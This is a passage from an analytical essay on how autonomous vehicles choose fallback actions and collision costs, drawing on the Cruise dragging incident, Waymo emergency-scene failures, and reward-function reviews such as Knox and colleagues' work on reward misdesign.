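The car stopped for less than a tenth of a second, then drove on for about 20 feet (6 metres) with the woman underneath, reaching 7.7 mph. It finally stopped 8.8 seconds after the first contact, and only because one rear wheel had turned by a different amount from the others, which put the software into a fault state and triggered an immediate stop. Exponent wrote that an attentive human driver would have known there had been some kind of impact and would not have continued without finding out what it was.

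The car moved because its fallback response was to pull over. According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), the software chose its response to a collision based on characteristics such as the other road users involved and the location and apparent severity of the impact. In many cases the car would pull over out of traffic, and in others it would stay where it was. Just before the impact, the lidar sensors used for this detected only the woman's raised leg. The software wrongly placed her at the side of the car, recorded a side impact and chose to pull over to the outermost lane. The car was already in that lane, but the software did not accept it as a place to stop because of a labelling error in the map.

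According to Exponent, the root cause of the dragging was that the software mistook the collision for a side impact. This was a perception error, as was the map error in a broader sense. But the specification made the car's permission to move depend on one uncertain estimate of where the impact was. The software's failure to recognise a pedestrian does not excuse the specification either, because for collisions Cruise treated every object that was not a motor vehicle or similarly large as a possible person. The software had registered a collision with someone who might be a pedestrian, could not locate that person, and was still allowed to drive.

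The threshold formula also applies here, with moving and staying reversed. If dragging a person is 10,000 times as bad as blocking a lane, a 0.01% chance that someone is under the car is enough to justify staying. The actual chance was far higher, and the benefit of moving was small because the Nissan had already stopped in the next lane. I would therefore split the blame roughly evenly between the perception system, which gave the wrong location, and the specification, which made the car's response to it dangerous.

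Cruise estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. It recalled the software in all 950 of its driverless systems. With the update, the car would have stayed still.

Uber's and Cruise's software shared a weakness. Each detected a person, lost track of her, and then planned as if she were no longer there.

### Blocking ambulances and entering emergency scenes

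Staying still was the right choice for the Cruise car, but other vehicles have done harm by not moving. City leaders in Austin, Texas, said that Waymo vehicles obstructed the response to a mass shooting in March 2026, according to *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026). In late May, a Waymo partly blocked the route of fire trucks heading to a burning apartment building in Dallas, as Shepardson reported for Reuters. In June, a police officer had to move another out of the way of crews heading to a gas explosion. TNW's *NHTSA demands autonomous vehicle companies fix first responder interference* describes that case and cites TechCrunch's count of at least six incidents through March in which emergency workers physically took control of a Waymo.

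In a letter to the developers of driverless systems on 8 July 2026, the head of NHTSA, Jonathan Morrison, described a clear pattern of vehicles driving into active emergency scenes, blocking ambulances and firefighters, and failing to respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire and traffic cones (NHTSA, 2026). He called this a "functional insufficiency" and said that emergency scenes "are not rare or extreme 'edge cases.'"

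How often a situation occurs affects how much engineering its fallback deserves. A developer might defend a crude response to something that happens once in 100 million miles. But ambulances and fire engines are on the streets of every large city every day, so a vehicle that drives there needs a specific way of dealing with them.

The letter also covers two opposite errors, driving into an emergency scene and failing to get out of an ambulance's way. An instruction to stop when in doubt helps prevent the first but makes the second worse.

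Little is public about how the developers answered. NHTSA asked them to present solutions in meetings by the end of July but set no penalties for failing to offer any. Waymo did not immediately respond to Reuters. Before the letter, it had told CNN that the incidents were a tiny fraction of its millions of rides and that it was working on the problems that cities and regulators had identified, according to Maxwell. That fraction, though it may well be tiny, is the wrong measure of this harm because one blocked ambulance can lead to a patient's death, however many other rides are uneventful.

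Governments have continued to pressure the companies. NHTSA announced in *Trump’s Transportation Department to AV Developers* that it had begun work on national performance standards for automated vehicles and on new safety guidance. A San Francisco supervisor proposed fining companies whose vehicles interfere with emergency operations, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *SF may soon fine autonomous vehicle companies for impeding emergency response* (2026).

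The problem persisted on November 10, when a Waymo vehicle on Interstate 280 in San Francisco tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic (Maxwell, 2026, *Waymo Tailgates, Tries to Pass CHP Blockade In SF*). *Waymos Get Kicked Off California Freeways Again After Viral Incident on I-280* (Barmann, 2026) presents this as the reason for California's freeway ban a week later. Waymo pointed to encounters with construction zones on Highway 101, according to *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (KTVU, 2026). Both probably contributed, since *Waymo temporarily suspends driverless freeway rides in all markets* (Weaver, 2026) mentions two incidents.

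### When a fleet stops together

One stopped car is usually a nuisance that other drivers can steer around. But vehicles that run the same software may all stop at once for the same reason, which can congest nearby roads.

This happened in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, when a power cut affected nearly a third of the city and traffic lights went dark. Waymo's vehicles treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes a vehicle asks a remote worker to confirm before it goes. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) attributes the citywide gridlock mainly to the size of the outage and the number of dark signals. In a passage that Stanford CIS quotes, the company also said that its vehicles had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals successfully, but acknowledged that they had sent so many requests at once that a backlog formed, and that the delays added to the congestion.

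A small excess of requests is enough to cause this. Suppose, using invented numbers, that remote workers can answer 20 requests a minute and a power cut raises the number of requests to 25. After 20 minutes, 100 vehicles are waiting, and the next vehicle to send a request will wait five minutes, possibly at the entrance to a junction. Each request may be sensible for the vehicle that sends it, because a short wait does little harm and a mistake at a junction could be serious, but together the requests make the wait long.

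Stanford CIS, a centre at Stanford's law school, pointed out that some of the robotaxis were blocking each other. Clearing such a jam may require moving particular vehicles first, which is difficult if the software and the remote workers treat each vehicle as independent. The formula above should therefore penalise stopping more heavily when more vehicles have already stopped nearby, because a second car stopping beside the first can block a street that was still passable.

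Waymo eventually told its vehicles to pull over and park, and returned them to their depots in waves. According to Smart Cities Dive, it then began an update to give the whole fleet more information about regional power cuts. The update should help in the next power cut, but any event that confuses many vehicles at once could expose the same weakness. Philip Koopman, an expert on automated vehicles at Carnegie Mellon University, argued in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that regulators should now demand proof that robotaxi companies can handle an earthquake.

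### Grading the fallback

Developers do not have to rely on a single response. Cruise had five levels for technical faults, which Exponent's analysis reproduces:

| Level | Condition of the vehicle | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Harmless fault | Finish the shift, then get service |
| 2 | Tolerable fault in a safety system | Finish the trip, under tighter limits if necessary, and return for repair |
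| 3 | Reduced performance that puts safe driving at risk | Pull over to a safe place at the roadside |
| 4 | Partial loss of the main driving system | Slow gradually and steer out of high-risk areas such as intersections |
| 5 | Total loss of the main driving system | Stop quickly in the lane |

This is much better than stopping in the lane for every fault, but the levels depend on how well the vehicle can still drive and don't account for who is nearby. A car at level 3 should normally pull over, but not if it has just hit someone. A car at level 5 may have to stop in its lane, even with an ambulance behind it. A useful specification needs a second scale for the surroundings, which rates how much harm stopping could cause at each place the car could still reach.

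An engineer could program the vehicle never to stop out of mere doubt on a railway crossing, inside a junction, in front of a fire station or in the only lane open to an emergency vehicle. The ban should not cover braking for a person in the way, because otherwise the car would have to hit someone to avoid stopping in a junction. The ban also has to apply before the car enters such a place, since a car already on a railway crossing when doubt arises has only bad options. The planner should therefore keep the car off the crossing unless the sensors detect room to get out on the far side.

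### Checking for people before moving

A car that has hit something or stopped close to people needs a stricter test before it moves again than the absence of a tracked pedestrian. If a person was near the car and the software has not detected them leaving, the planner should treat them as still there.

A camera on the Cruise car's left side showed the woman's feet and lower legs from the impact until the car stopped, and the software briefly detected her legs but did not classify or track them. The traction control system also activated 3.8 seconds after the impact because her body was resisting the car's movement. A rule requiring the car to stop at any unexplained resistance after a collision would have ended the dragging about two seconds before the wheel fault did. A rule against moving until a person had checked would have been better still.

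Such a rule will sometimes leave a car stopped in the road after it has hit a traffic cone. This is a drawback, particularly on a freeway, where a car stopped in a traffic lane could cause another crash. On a city street at low speed, the case for staying stopped is very strong.

### Remote help and its limits

Remote workers can resolve many situations that software handles poorly, such as when it is unclear whether a line of cones closes a lane or only narrows it. They can do little in an emergency that develops in seconds. The Cruise car began moving again 1.83 seconds after it hit the woman, which left too little time for anyone to connect, understand the scene and intervene. Investigators could not establish exactly what Cruise's remote assistance team had seen that evening, according to Fortune (2024).

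Remote workers also make mistakes, such as the false answer about the school bus in Austin. Remote help is most likely to fail in a citywide emergency, when it is most needed. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the San Francisco power cut disrupted mobile networks as well as traffic lights, and warns that an earthquake, flood or fire could leave hundreds of robotaxis stalled.

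A specification therefore has to include what the vehicle does if its request for help goes unanswered. At a junction where the traffic lights are out, it might take its turn as the law requires, or turn into a side street and park. After a possible collision with a person, it should stay where it is until it gets an answer, however long that takes. The developer should also test the system with every vehicle requesting help at once, and with no connection.

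### Obeying people who direct traffic

Police officers, firefighters and road workers often direct drivers to do things that signs and signals forbid, such as driving through a red light or turning around on a one-way street. The software has to recognise the gesture, decide whether the person has the authority to make it, and give it priority over the usual rules. It also has to remember the instruction when a passing truck hides the person who gave it. The vehicle on Interstate 280 had a simpler task because it only had to stay behind the patrol cars.

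Sometimes the easiest solution is for emergency workers to move the vehicle themselves. This works only if they can do it in seconds, without waiting on the phone for the company. It also takes an officer away from the emergency, as it did in Austin and at the gas explosion, so vehicles still need to be able to get out of the way by themselves. An officer in the street can usually judge where the car should go better than a remote worker can. But the officer may not know that the car has just hit someone, so the vehicle should give a warning that is impossible to miss before it lets anyone drive it away.

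## Writing human costs as weights and limits, and checking what they imply

The braking threshold for a possible person in the road depended on an invented ratio, with hitting someone counted as 10,000 times as bad as stopping for nothing. The developer of a real vehicle has to choose such numbers, usually as weights in the planner's cost function. These numbers are easy to choose by feel, but a few lines of arithmetic can show that they would make the vehicle take risks its designers never intended.

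### Building the cost function

The Stanford engineers Gerdes and Thornton (2016), in *Implementable Ethics for Autonomous Vehicles*, start with a formula that control engineers use for steering. The planner looks at *N* points in time along a possible movement. At each point, *e* is the distance between the vehicle and the path it should follow, and *δ* is the steering angle:

$$J=C_1\sum_{i=1}^{N}e(i)^2+C_2\sum_{j=1}^{N-1}\left|\delta(j+1)-\delta(j)\right|$$

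The first sum grows when the car strays from its path, and the second grows when it steers a lot. The weights *C*<sub>1</sub> and *C*<sub>2</sub> determine how much each matters.

For example, a car that has just passed a cyclist may be half a metre from the centre of its lane. A sharp return gives errors of 0.5, 0.2, 0, 0 and 0 metres at five points in time and requires 12 degrees of steering changes in total. A gentle return gives errors of 0.5, 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 metres but requires only 4 degrees. If *C*<sub>1</sub> is 100 and *C*<sub>2</sub> is 1, the sharp return costs 41 and the gentle one 59, so the planner chooses the sharp return. If *C*<sub>2</sub> is 5 instead, the costs are 89 and 75, so it chooses the gentle one.

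The formula does not yet include collisions. The simplest way to add them is with a third term, *C*<sub>3</sub>*q*, where *q* is the probability of a collision. For example, the door of a parked car just ahead might open, with a 0.1% chance that the sharp return hits it and a 0.01% chance that the gentle one does. With the first pair of weights, the planner still returns sharply unless *C*<sub>3</sub> is above 20,000. A collision weight of 5,000 adds only 5 points to the sharp return and 0.5 to the gentle one, even though it is far larger than the other weights, 100 and 1.

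Gerdes and Thornton simulated a car on a two-lane road with a shoulder, where an obstacle blocks the car's lane. When they made the lane boundaries constraints, or gave crossing them a very high cost, the car stopped and stayed there, leaving a larger obstacle for the traffic behind. When they gave crossing the centre line a low cost and added a constraint against hitting other vehicles, the car passed on the left if nothing was coming, and could use the shoulder if the oncoming lane was too dangerous. In *Autonomous vehicle motion planning with ethical considerations*, Thornton (2018) tested a real vehicle on a similar problem, an obstructed two-lane road with a double yellow line, and showed how the choice between costs and constraints affected its steering.

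Gerdes and Thornton compare a cost function to consequentialism, which judges an act by its results, and a constraint to deontology, which holds that some acts are wrong even if they would bring better results. Virtue ethics, which asks what character an agent should have, guides the weights: an automated taxi might put more weight on comfort, like a good chauffeur, and an automated ambulance might keep farther from pedestrians. The comparison lets non-engineers discuss a specification, but it is inexact. Most deontologists care who causes a harm, whereas a constraint against contact applies no matter who causes the contact.

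Gerdes and Thornton would make collision avoidance a constraint and most traffic laws a cost. Human drivers already weigh these laws against other aims when they roll through stop signs or cross a double yellow line to pass a double-parked car. Treating the yellow line as a cost is reasonable when the car can see that the road is empty. Treating the duty to stop for a school bus this way is much less reasonable, because that duty protects children whom the sensors may not have detected. If the planner estimates almost no probability that a child is there, it will tend to drive on to avoid the delay, which is certain. Laws that protect people the vehicle cannot see should therefore be constraints.

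### How many crashes a weight accepts

Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, proposed a way to test a collision weight without running any software. Every cost or reward function gives some value *V* to arriving safely, to crashing on the way and to staying parked. At some crash probability *q*, taking the trip and staying parked are equally good. This is the indifference point:

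$$(1-q)V_{\text{arrive}}+qV_{\text{crash}}=V_{\text{parked}}\qquad\text{so}\qquad q=\frac{V_{\text{arrive}}-V_{\text{parked}}}{V_{\text{arrive}}-V_{\text{crash}}}$$

Suppose arriving is worth 100, staying parked 0 and a crash −500. Driving and staying parked then have equal expected value when the probability of a crash, *q*, is 100/600, so the vehicle would drive even if it crashed on nearly one trip in six. To tolerate no more than one crash in 80,000 trips, the value of a crash has to be about −8 million.

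The figure of 80,000 matches Goodall's crash rate for a typical American driver, one crash per 257,000 kilometres, if each trip is 3.2 kilometres long. For 10-kilometre trips, the same rate allows one crash in 25,700 trips, and a penalty of −2.6 million is enough. Developers therefore can't copy a penalty from one service to another without checking the trip length and the value of arrival.

An indifference point is the worst safety record at which driving still scores higher than staying parked, so a vehicle's actual record may be far better. With a penalty of −500, the planner still chooses a route with a 0.1% chance of a crash over an equally fast one with a 1% chance. But it will accept a loss of at most 6 points, or 6% of the value of arriving, to remove a 1% chance of a crash. The weight matters most when the safer option is slower and when the vehicle should not be driving, for example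 in a storm.

### What the 2021 review found

Knox and colleagues applied this check to published research on reinforcement learning, in which software practises a task, usually in simulation, and gradually changes its behaviour to collect more reward. They reviewed 19 publications and studied 10 in detail, writing to the researchers for information that the papers left out.

Nine of the ten reward functions allowed a comparison between staying parked and driving halfway before crashing, and seven of those nine gave the crash the higher score. One was for a racing video game, where a crash matters less. The reward published in 2017 with CARLA, a popular driving simulator, gave one point per metre of progress and took away 0.00002 points for total damage to the car. Wrecking the car lowered the score as much as losing 0.02 millimetres of progress. On a 1-kilometre route, crashing halfway scored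 501 and staying parked scored 0.

The other two functions scored a crash as the worst outcome but still favoured driving even when crashes were frequent. One, from 2018, covered crossing junctions with a blocked view. It gave 1 point for getting across, −10 for a collision and −0.01 for every 0.2 seconds. Knox and colleagues assumed that a crossing takes 4 seconds and that the attempt ends after 20 seconds. Success then scores 0.8, waiting until time runs out scores −1, and a crash halfway scores −10.1. Crossing and waiting have the same average score when the chance of a crash is 1.8/10.9, or about one in six. Since each crossing is about 20 metres long, this amounts to a crash every 110 metres.

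Under the strictest function, from the 2019 system LeTS-Drive, one crash per kilometre was acceptable. (The paper's appendix prints the score for that crash as −516, which omits a penalty for speed. Including the penalty gives about −2,342, the score that produces the published result.) One crash per kilometre is still 2,000 times the review's rough estimate of the crash rate for drunk 16- and 17-year-olds.

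The exact distances depend on assumptions about route length and speed, but the ranking of crashes above parking mostly does not, because the gaps are in the hundreds of points. These functions wrongly scored a dangerous drive above no drive. They did not encourage crashing itself, because a crash usually ended the drive and the software lost any points it could have earned on the rest of the route.

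A researcher might defend a low penalty on the grounds that untrained software crashes constantly and, with a penalty of −8 million, may learn never to move. Knox and colleagues answer that developers can start with software that already drives better, or begin with a small penalty and raise it in stages to its true value. They did not test the second suggestion, but it seems right in principle, since the harm of a crash does not depend on how well the vehicle has learned to drive.

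### Eight checks and the people missing from the sum

The review offers eight checks. Failing any of the first four reveals a flaw, while failing one of the last four is a warning that needs investigation.

| Check | Example in driving |
|---|---|
| Rewarding habits instead of outcomes | A reward for staying in the lane centre discourages giving a cyclist room |
| Ranking outcomes differently from people | A crash halfway scores more than staying parked |
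| Accepting too much risk | The indifference point is one crash in six trips |
| Leaving a loophole | The car circles to collect the same progress reward repeatedly |
| Missing attributes | Passengers' comfort has no effect on the score |
| Counting something twice | Both the collision penalty and the repair bill include damage to the car |
| Tuning by trial and error | Developers adjust weights until the car drives well in one simulator |
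| Incomplete description | Nobody reports the time limit or the length of a time step |

Thirteen of the 19 publications clearly used rewards for habits such as driving near the lane centre, not changing lanes or keeping the steering straight. These habits usually go with good driving, but a planner that pursues them for their own sake will keep to its lane even when someone on the pavement is behaving unpredictably and moving over would be safer. All eight research teams that explained how they chose their rewards had used trial and error.

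A missing attribute is the hardest flaw to notice because it produces no strange number to investigate. Leaving an attribute out gives it a weight of zero. Knox and colleagues list progress, time, collisions, legality, fuel, wear on the vehicle, passengers' experience and effects on the world outside. Well-known public measures such as miles per collision cover only two of these, distance and one kind of failure.

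Even a function with terms for progress, collisions, comfort and traffic law gives the same score to a three-minute stop in an empty side street and a three-minute stop in front of an ambulance, unless a law happens to distinguish them. Designers can look for such omissions by constructing pairs of trajectories that score the same and asking whether anyone affected would object to one of them. *A Framework for Human-Reason-Aligned Trajectory Evaluation in Automated Vehicles* (2025) starts with the people involved instead of the scores. An evaluator lists them and their reasons, then judges whether the chosen trajectory respects those reasons. The paper's example is a vehicle behind a slow cyclist on a road with double solid lines. This method helps most with people near the vehicle, since an evaluator could still forget someone farther away, such as the patient waiting for the ambulance.

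After naming an attribute, the programmer still has to decide how to measure it. If progress is measured as the share of the route completed, a service that always drops passengers halfway scores the same as one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest before they start. Most passengers would prefer the second. Passengers' experience is even harder to measure, because late braking can frighten people even when the car was always going to stop in time.

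The terms also have different units. Knox and colleagues suggest converting everything to money, using figures such as the $11.6 million that the US Department of Transportation assigned to preventing one death in 2020. This makes the weights easier to defend, but the indifference point still needs checking. If a completed trip is worth $20 and death is the only harm, the function breaks even at one death in about 580,000 trips. With trips of 10 kilometres, that is one death in 5.8 million kilometres. Goodall cites American figures for 2009 in which one vehicle was involved in a fatal crash for every 105 million kilometres driven. An autonomous vehicle could therefore be about 18 times as deadly and still break even, so a developer who wants it to be at least as safe as human drivers needs a separate limit.

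### Reward functions in 2025 and 2026

Researchers have made more progress on rewarding outcomes than on setting penalties for collisions. *CaRL* (Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues, 2025) rewards little except the share of the route completed. Breaking a softer rule, such as the speed limit, reduces the reward for progress, and a collision ends the drive. The paper compares this with an older reward, Roach, which rewards the car for matching an ideal speed, position and direction set by hand-written rules. Because Roach rewarded the car for standing still at red lights, some versions learned to wait through the green light for the next red.

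The comparison used a driving score out of 100, which combines route completion with a deduction for each infraction. When the software learned from small batches of experience, Roach did better, scoring 34 to CaRL's 21. With batches four times as large, CaRL reached 38 and Roach collapsed to 2. After much longer training, CaRL scored 64. Rewarding habits can thus help when training is limited, but may prevent the software from benefiting from more. (The simulator told the software exactly where everything was, so the scores say nothing about perception.)

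CaRL still fails the test with the parked car. Completing the route earns 100 and a collision subtracts 1, so crashing halfway scores about 49, compared with 0 for staying parked. Jaeger and colleagues kept the penalty small so that the software would not learn early in training to avoid driving. Knox and colleagues wanted to solve this problem by raising the penalty in stages, which would be worth trying here.

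Other recent rewards have similar indifference points. *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) deals with junctions, and *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025) trains simulated drivers on roads they share with each other. *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) penalises hitting pedestrians and cyclists more than hitting vehicles. In *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026), the collision penalty varies at random during training and rises with speed, so the table uses the strictest setting at 10 metres per second. The table's figures assume that staying parked scores 0 and that a crash prevents arrival, and they leave out the smaller rewards that accumulate during the drive.

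| Reward function | Arriving | Collision | Indifference point |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* | 100 | −50 | 67% |
| *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* | 1 | −0.75 | 57% |
| *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning*, hitting a vehicle | 25 | −10 | 71% |
| *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning*, hitting a pedestrian or cyclist | 25 | −15 | 63% |
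| *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, strictest setting | 1 | −4 | 20% |

In *Building reliable sim driving agents*, a vehicle can continue after a collision. If it hits something once and then arrives, it scores 0.25, which is better than staying parked, so even a certain collision is acceptable under this reward. In the ethics-aware reward, leaving the road carries a penalty of 15, the same as hitting a pedestrian. Researchers in safe reinforcement learning often add a separate limit on risk, which could rule out much of what the reward alone would accept. All these rewards trained software in simulation, and none of the percentages is a measured crash rate. It would be dangerous for a developer to reuse one of these rewards to decide whether and how a real vehicle should drive.

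Recent papers also still reward driving habits. *Kinematics-Aware Latent World Models for Data-Efficient Autonomous Driving* (2026) penalises distance from the lane centre. *Beyond Policy Support* (October 2026) multiplies progress by several factors, including one for position in the lane. It also gives the same score of −5 to any collision and to straying more than half a metre outside the drivable area, so hitting a child counts as no worse than driving onto an empty verge. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) lists a small bonus for every moment without a collision, which a car could earn by staying parked.

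A newer approach is to train one network on many weights. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (Sisask et al., 2026) draws a random collision weight for each simulated car and gives it to the network as an input, so the simulation includes both careful and reckless drivers. At 10 metres per second, the most careful car loses 2 points in a collision, the value of eight waypoints along its route, while the most reckless loses almost nothing. If a real vehicle used such a network, engineers could make it more cautious without retraining it, but they would still have to decide how cautious it should be.

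### Why not use a huge penalty

A developer who accepts the arithmetic might enter −8 million. The planner then has to combine that number with comfort and steering terms worth a few points, and the difference in scale can cause numerical errors. Many planners improve a trajectory in steps, each in the direction that lowers the cost fastest. The steps have to be short enough not to overshoot where the cost curves most sharply, which makes progress slow in flatter directions. If the curvature in two directions differs by a factor of 8 million, the simplest method of this kind needs nearly three million steps to halve the error in the flatter one. Better methods need far fewer, but they can still lose precision. In the 32-bit arithmetic that many computers use, numbers near 8 million are 0.5 apart, so if every option carries the penalty, smaller differences in comfort are lost to rounding.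 Gerdes and Thornton warn that such a planner may produce rapidly changing commands or extreme actions.

Even with perfect arithmetic, a large enough loss can let a very doubtful probability control the decision. If a collision counts as −8 million points, a 1 in 100,000 chance of one subtracts 80 points, almost as much as arriving is worth. If a shadow makes the estimate switch back and forth between zero and 1 in 100,000, the car may alternate between driving on and braking hard. Gerdes and Thornton compare this problem to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because the possible penalty for not believing is so great.

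A constraint avoids the huge number, since the planner can compare the trajectories within the limit using ordinary weights. Gerdes and Thornton argue that this suits collisions better, since the car should avoid one however abrupt the steering has to be. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, make a similar case for training neural networks, and point out that sometimes no weight gives the desired result. An invented example shows how this can happen when a car comes up behind a cyclist:

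| Manoeuvre | Delay | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Overtake at once | 0 | 10 |
| Overtake slowly | 6 | 6 |
| Wait for a wider road | 10 | 1 |

For each manoeuvre, the planner adds the delay to the risk multiplied by a weight. The car overtakes at once if the weight is below 1.11 and waits if it is above. No weight makes it overtake slowly. With a limit of 6 on risk, the planner picks slow overtaking because it is the fastest manoeuvre allowed.

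Ramirez and colleagues also argue that limits make developers more accountable, because anyone can check whether a system meets a stated limit and see when that limit is relaxed. Lowering a weight can relax the requirement just as much but look like routine tuning. They do not recommend limits for mere preferences such as a smoother ride, and they concede that a network can meet a limit on its training data and break it on new data.

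Their argument is persuasive for requirements that a developer can state in advance, but it is harder to apply on the road, where no moving car has zero chance of hitting anyone. Engineers therefore have to turn "do not collide" into something like a minimum clearance of 0.4 metres or a maximum probability of collision. Choosing that number requires the moral judgement that previously went into choosing the weight. The advantage is that a regulator can measure whether a car keeps 0.4 metres of clearance.

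Uncertainty is greatest where something hides the people at risk. In *Value Sensitive Design for Autonomous Vehicle Motion Planning*, Thornton, Lewis and colleagues studied a car approaching a crosswalk with a blocked view. They used value sensitive design, which turns the values of the people affected into engineering requirements and revises those requirements over several rounds. A ban on every possible collision could leave the car unable to pass at any useful speed, so they instead calculated the best acceleration for each probability that somebody was crossing. They then ran the software on a real vehicle on a closed course. A sensible specification for this crosswalk would combine a maximum speed wherever the view is blocked with a cost that slows the car further as a pedestrian becomes more likely.

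### When no trajectory meets every limit

Each added constraint removes some trajectories, and eventually none may remain. An optimiser then reports that the problem is infeasible, which is no help to a moving car. The usual remedy is a slack variable, a number *s* that measures how far the vehicle goes past a limit:

$$\min_{u,\;s\ge 0}\;J(u)+W\,s\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad g(u)\le s$$

Here *u* is the set of steering and braking commands, and the original limit was *g(u)* ≤ 0. The planner may now break the limit, but each unit of violation adds a penalty of *W*. If there are several limits, each has its own slack variable and weight.

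Suppose a car is too close to a badly parked lorry to stop. It should stay 0.4 metres from the lorry and should not cross a double yellow line, but the lane is 0.1 metres too narrow for both. If breaking the clearance limit costs 1,000 points per metre and crossing the line costs 200 points per metre, squeezing past costs 100 points and crossing costs 20, so the car crosses the line. With the weights swapped, it would squeeze past. When the car cannot meet both limits, they become costs again, and the weights determine which limit it breaks.

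Gerdes and Thornton describe the high cost as taking over only when the limits conflict, but this is true only if *W* is large enough. If the car gains more per metre by breaking the limit than *W* takes away, it will break the limit even on an empty road. Engineers often square the slack to make the calculation smoother, but the penalty for the first few centimetres is then almost zero. If each metre of lost clearance lowers the rest of the cost by 100 points and the penalty is 1,000*s*², the total cost is lowest when the car goes 5 centimetres past the limit. A specified clearance of 0.4 metres becomes 0.35 in ordinary driving, so anyone judging the specification needs the slack weights as well as the limits.

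For collisions, Gerdes and Thornton propose a ranking modelled on Asimov's laws. The vehicle should not hit a pedestrian or cyclist. It should not hit another vehicle unless the first rule requires it, and it should not hit anything else unless one of the first two rules requires it. They would enforce the ranking with slack weights. For the order to hold in every case, the smallest violation of the first rule must carry a larger penalty than the largest violation of the second, which again requires enormous ratios between weights. Planners that compare ranked rules one at a time avoid those ratios.

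### A correct sum can still be unacceptable

Suppose the weights pass every check and the planner works perfectly, but a crash is unavoidable and the car must hit one of two motorcyclists. The rider with a helmet has a 6% chance of dying if hit, and the rider without one has a 10% chance (both figures are invented). A planner that minimises expected deaths hits the rider with the helmet. Goodall used this example to show that a vehicle can minimise total harm and still do something most people would call unfair. For the same reason, his planner would crash into the car with the better safety rating, or into the cheaper car if it counted only repair costs.

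Gerdes and Thornton add that such programming would discourage people from wearing helmets. That worry seems exaggerated, because a helmet also protects its wearer in every crash where no computer chose the victim. With the figures above, the planners' choices would have to raise the crash rate of helmeted riders by 25% and lower that of other riders by 25% before wearing a helmet became the more dangerous option. Choices between two motorcyclists are surely too rare to have that large an effect. The fairness objection, that the car uses a rider's precautions as a reason to hit him, does not depend on how often such choices occur.

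Better data on who dies in crashes would make this problem worse. Goodall cites Leonard Evans's analysis of American crashes, in which a woman was 28% more likely to die than a man of similar age, a 70-year-old driver was three times as likely to die as a 20-year-old, and a drunk driver was twice as likely to die as a sober one. A car that could recognise these differences would, all else equal, steer towards young men rather than old women, and towards sober drivers rather than drunk ones. The arithmetic is correct, so the remedy has to be to exclude some facts from the calculation even when they improve the prediction.

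Current sensors make some of these choices impossible anyway. Gerdes and Thornton show how much a laser scanner's picture of a street differs from what a human driver sees. Software that recognises a cyclist may not detect which way he is leaning, let alone whether he is wearing a helmet. If the car has to steer harder to hit the supposedly safer target, and so hits it faster, the extra speed can easily cancel a difference of four percentage points. But sensor limits are a weak safeguard, because cameras improve every year and the fairness problem would remain.

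### Counting collisions instead of predicting injuries

Gerdes and Thornton would therefore have the vehicle avoid collisions without estimating who would be hurt. The software only needs to sort objects into broad categories, and wearing a helmet doesn't affect its decisions because no term includes it. Gerdes and Thornton accept that this will sometimes give a worse total outcome, such as expensive property damage to avoid a minor injury to a pedestrian. They think society might accept this in return for clear priorities, since unavoidable collisions should be rare.

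An objective that counts collisions should at least include impact speed too. Otherwise, nothing in it favours braking once a collision is certain. Uber's software in Tempe had a similar defect. Minimising collisions first and impact speed second is probably the best simple objective, because the vehicle can measure speeds far more reliably than it can predict injuries, and lowering impact speed helps almost everyone.

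A planner that uses only speed treats frontal and driver's-side impacts as equal, but by the figures that Davnall cites, a driver at 48 km/h is about eight times as likely to die if the impact is on the driver's side instead of the front. The strict ranking can also go badly wrong, because it would have the car hit a full minibus at 60 km/h to avoid brushing a cyclist at 5 km/h.

The software can also assign the wrong category. Uber's software labelled the woman in Tempe as a vehicle several times, which would have given her less protection under this ranking. A planner can reduce this danger by treating each object as the most vulnerable road user it could plausibly be.

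A planner that counts only collisions leaves out harms without contact, such as when a car forces a cyclist into a ditch. Gerdes and Thornton acknowledge that a vehicle might avoid its own accident in a way that makes a collision between others unavoidable, and hope that communication between vehicles and suitable constraints could prevent this. Communication will not help a cyclist who has no transmitter, so the planner needs limits on how much room the car takes from other people, even when it never touches them.

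A developer can recover much of the lost information without considering whether a rider wears a helmet. The severity term could depend on the speed and direction of the impact and on whether the person is on foot, on two wheels or inside a vehicle, while ignoring age, sex, sobriety and protective equipment. Whether to include a vehicle's type is harder to decide. That information helps the planner avoid hitting a bus with forty people aboard, but it would also let the planner choose to hit the car with the strongest frame.

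## Ranking rules for situations in which they conflict

A car has broken down on a two-lane road and blocks its lane. Drivers may not cross the solid double line into the other lane, where a cyclist 40 metres away is approaching at 5 metres per second. An automated vehicle comes up behind the stalled car and has to go 1.2 metres over the line to pass it.

The autonomous vehicle could stay where it is until a tow truck clears the lane in 40 minutes. It could cross the line now at 5 metres per second and meet the cyclist beside the stalled car, with 0.9 metres between them. Or it could wait about 8 seconds for the cyclist to go by, then cross. Most human drivers would do this last one without much thought. A planner does the same only if someone has decided that giving the cyclist room matters more than avoiding a short delay, and that avoiding a long delay matters more than not crossing the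 line.

### How a rulebook compares trajectories

*Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) describes how the self-driving car developer nuTonomy wrote such decisions down. A rulebook is a set of rules with a priority order, though some pairs of rules may be unranked. Each rule is a formula that measures how badly a trajectory violates it, and zero means full compliance.

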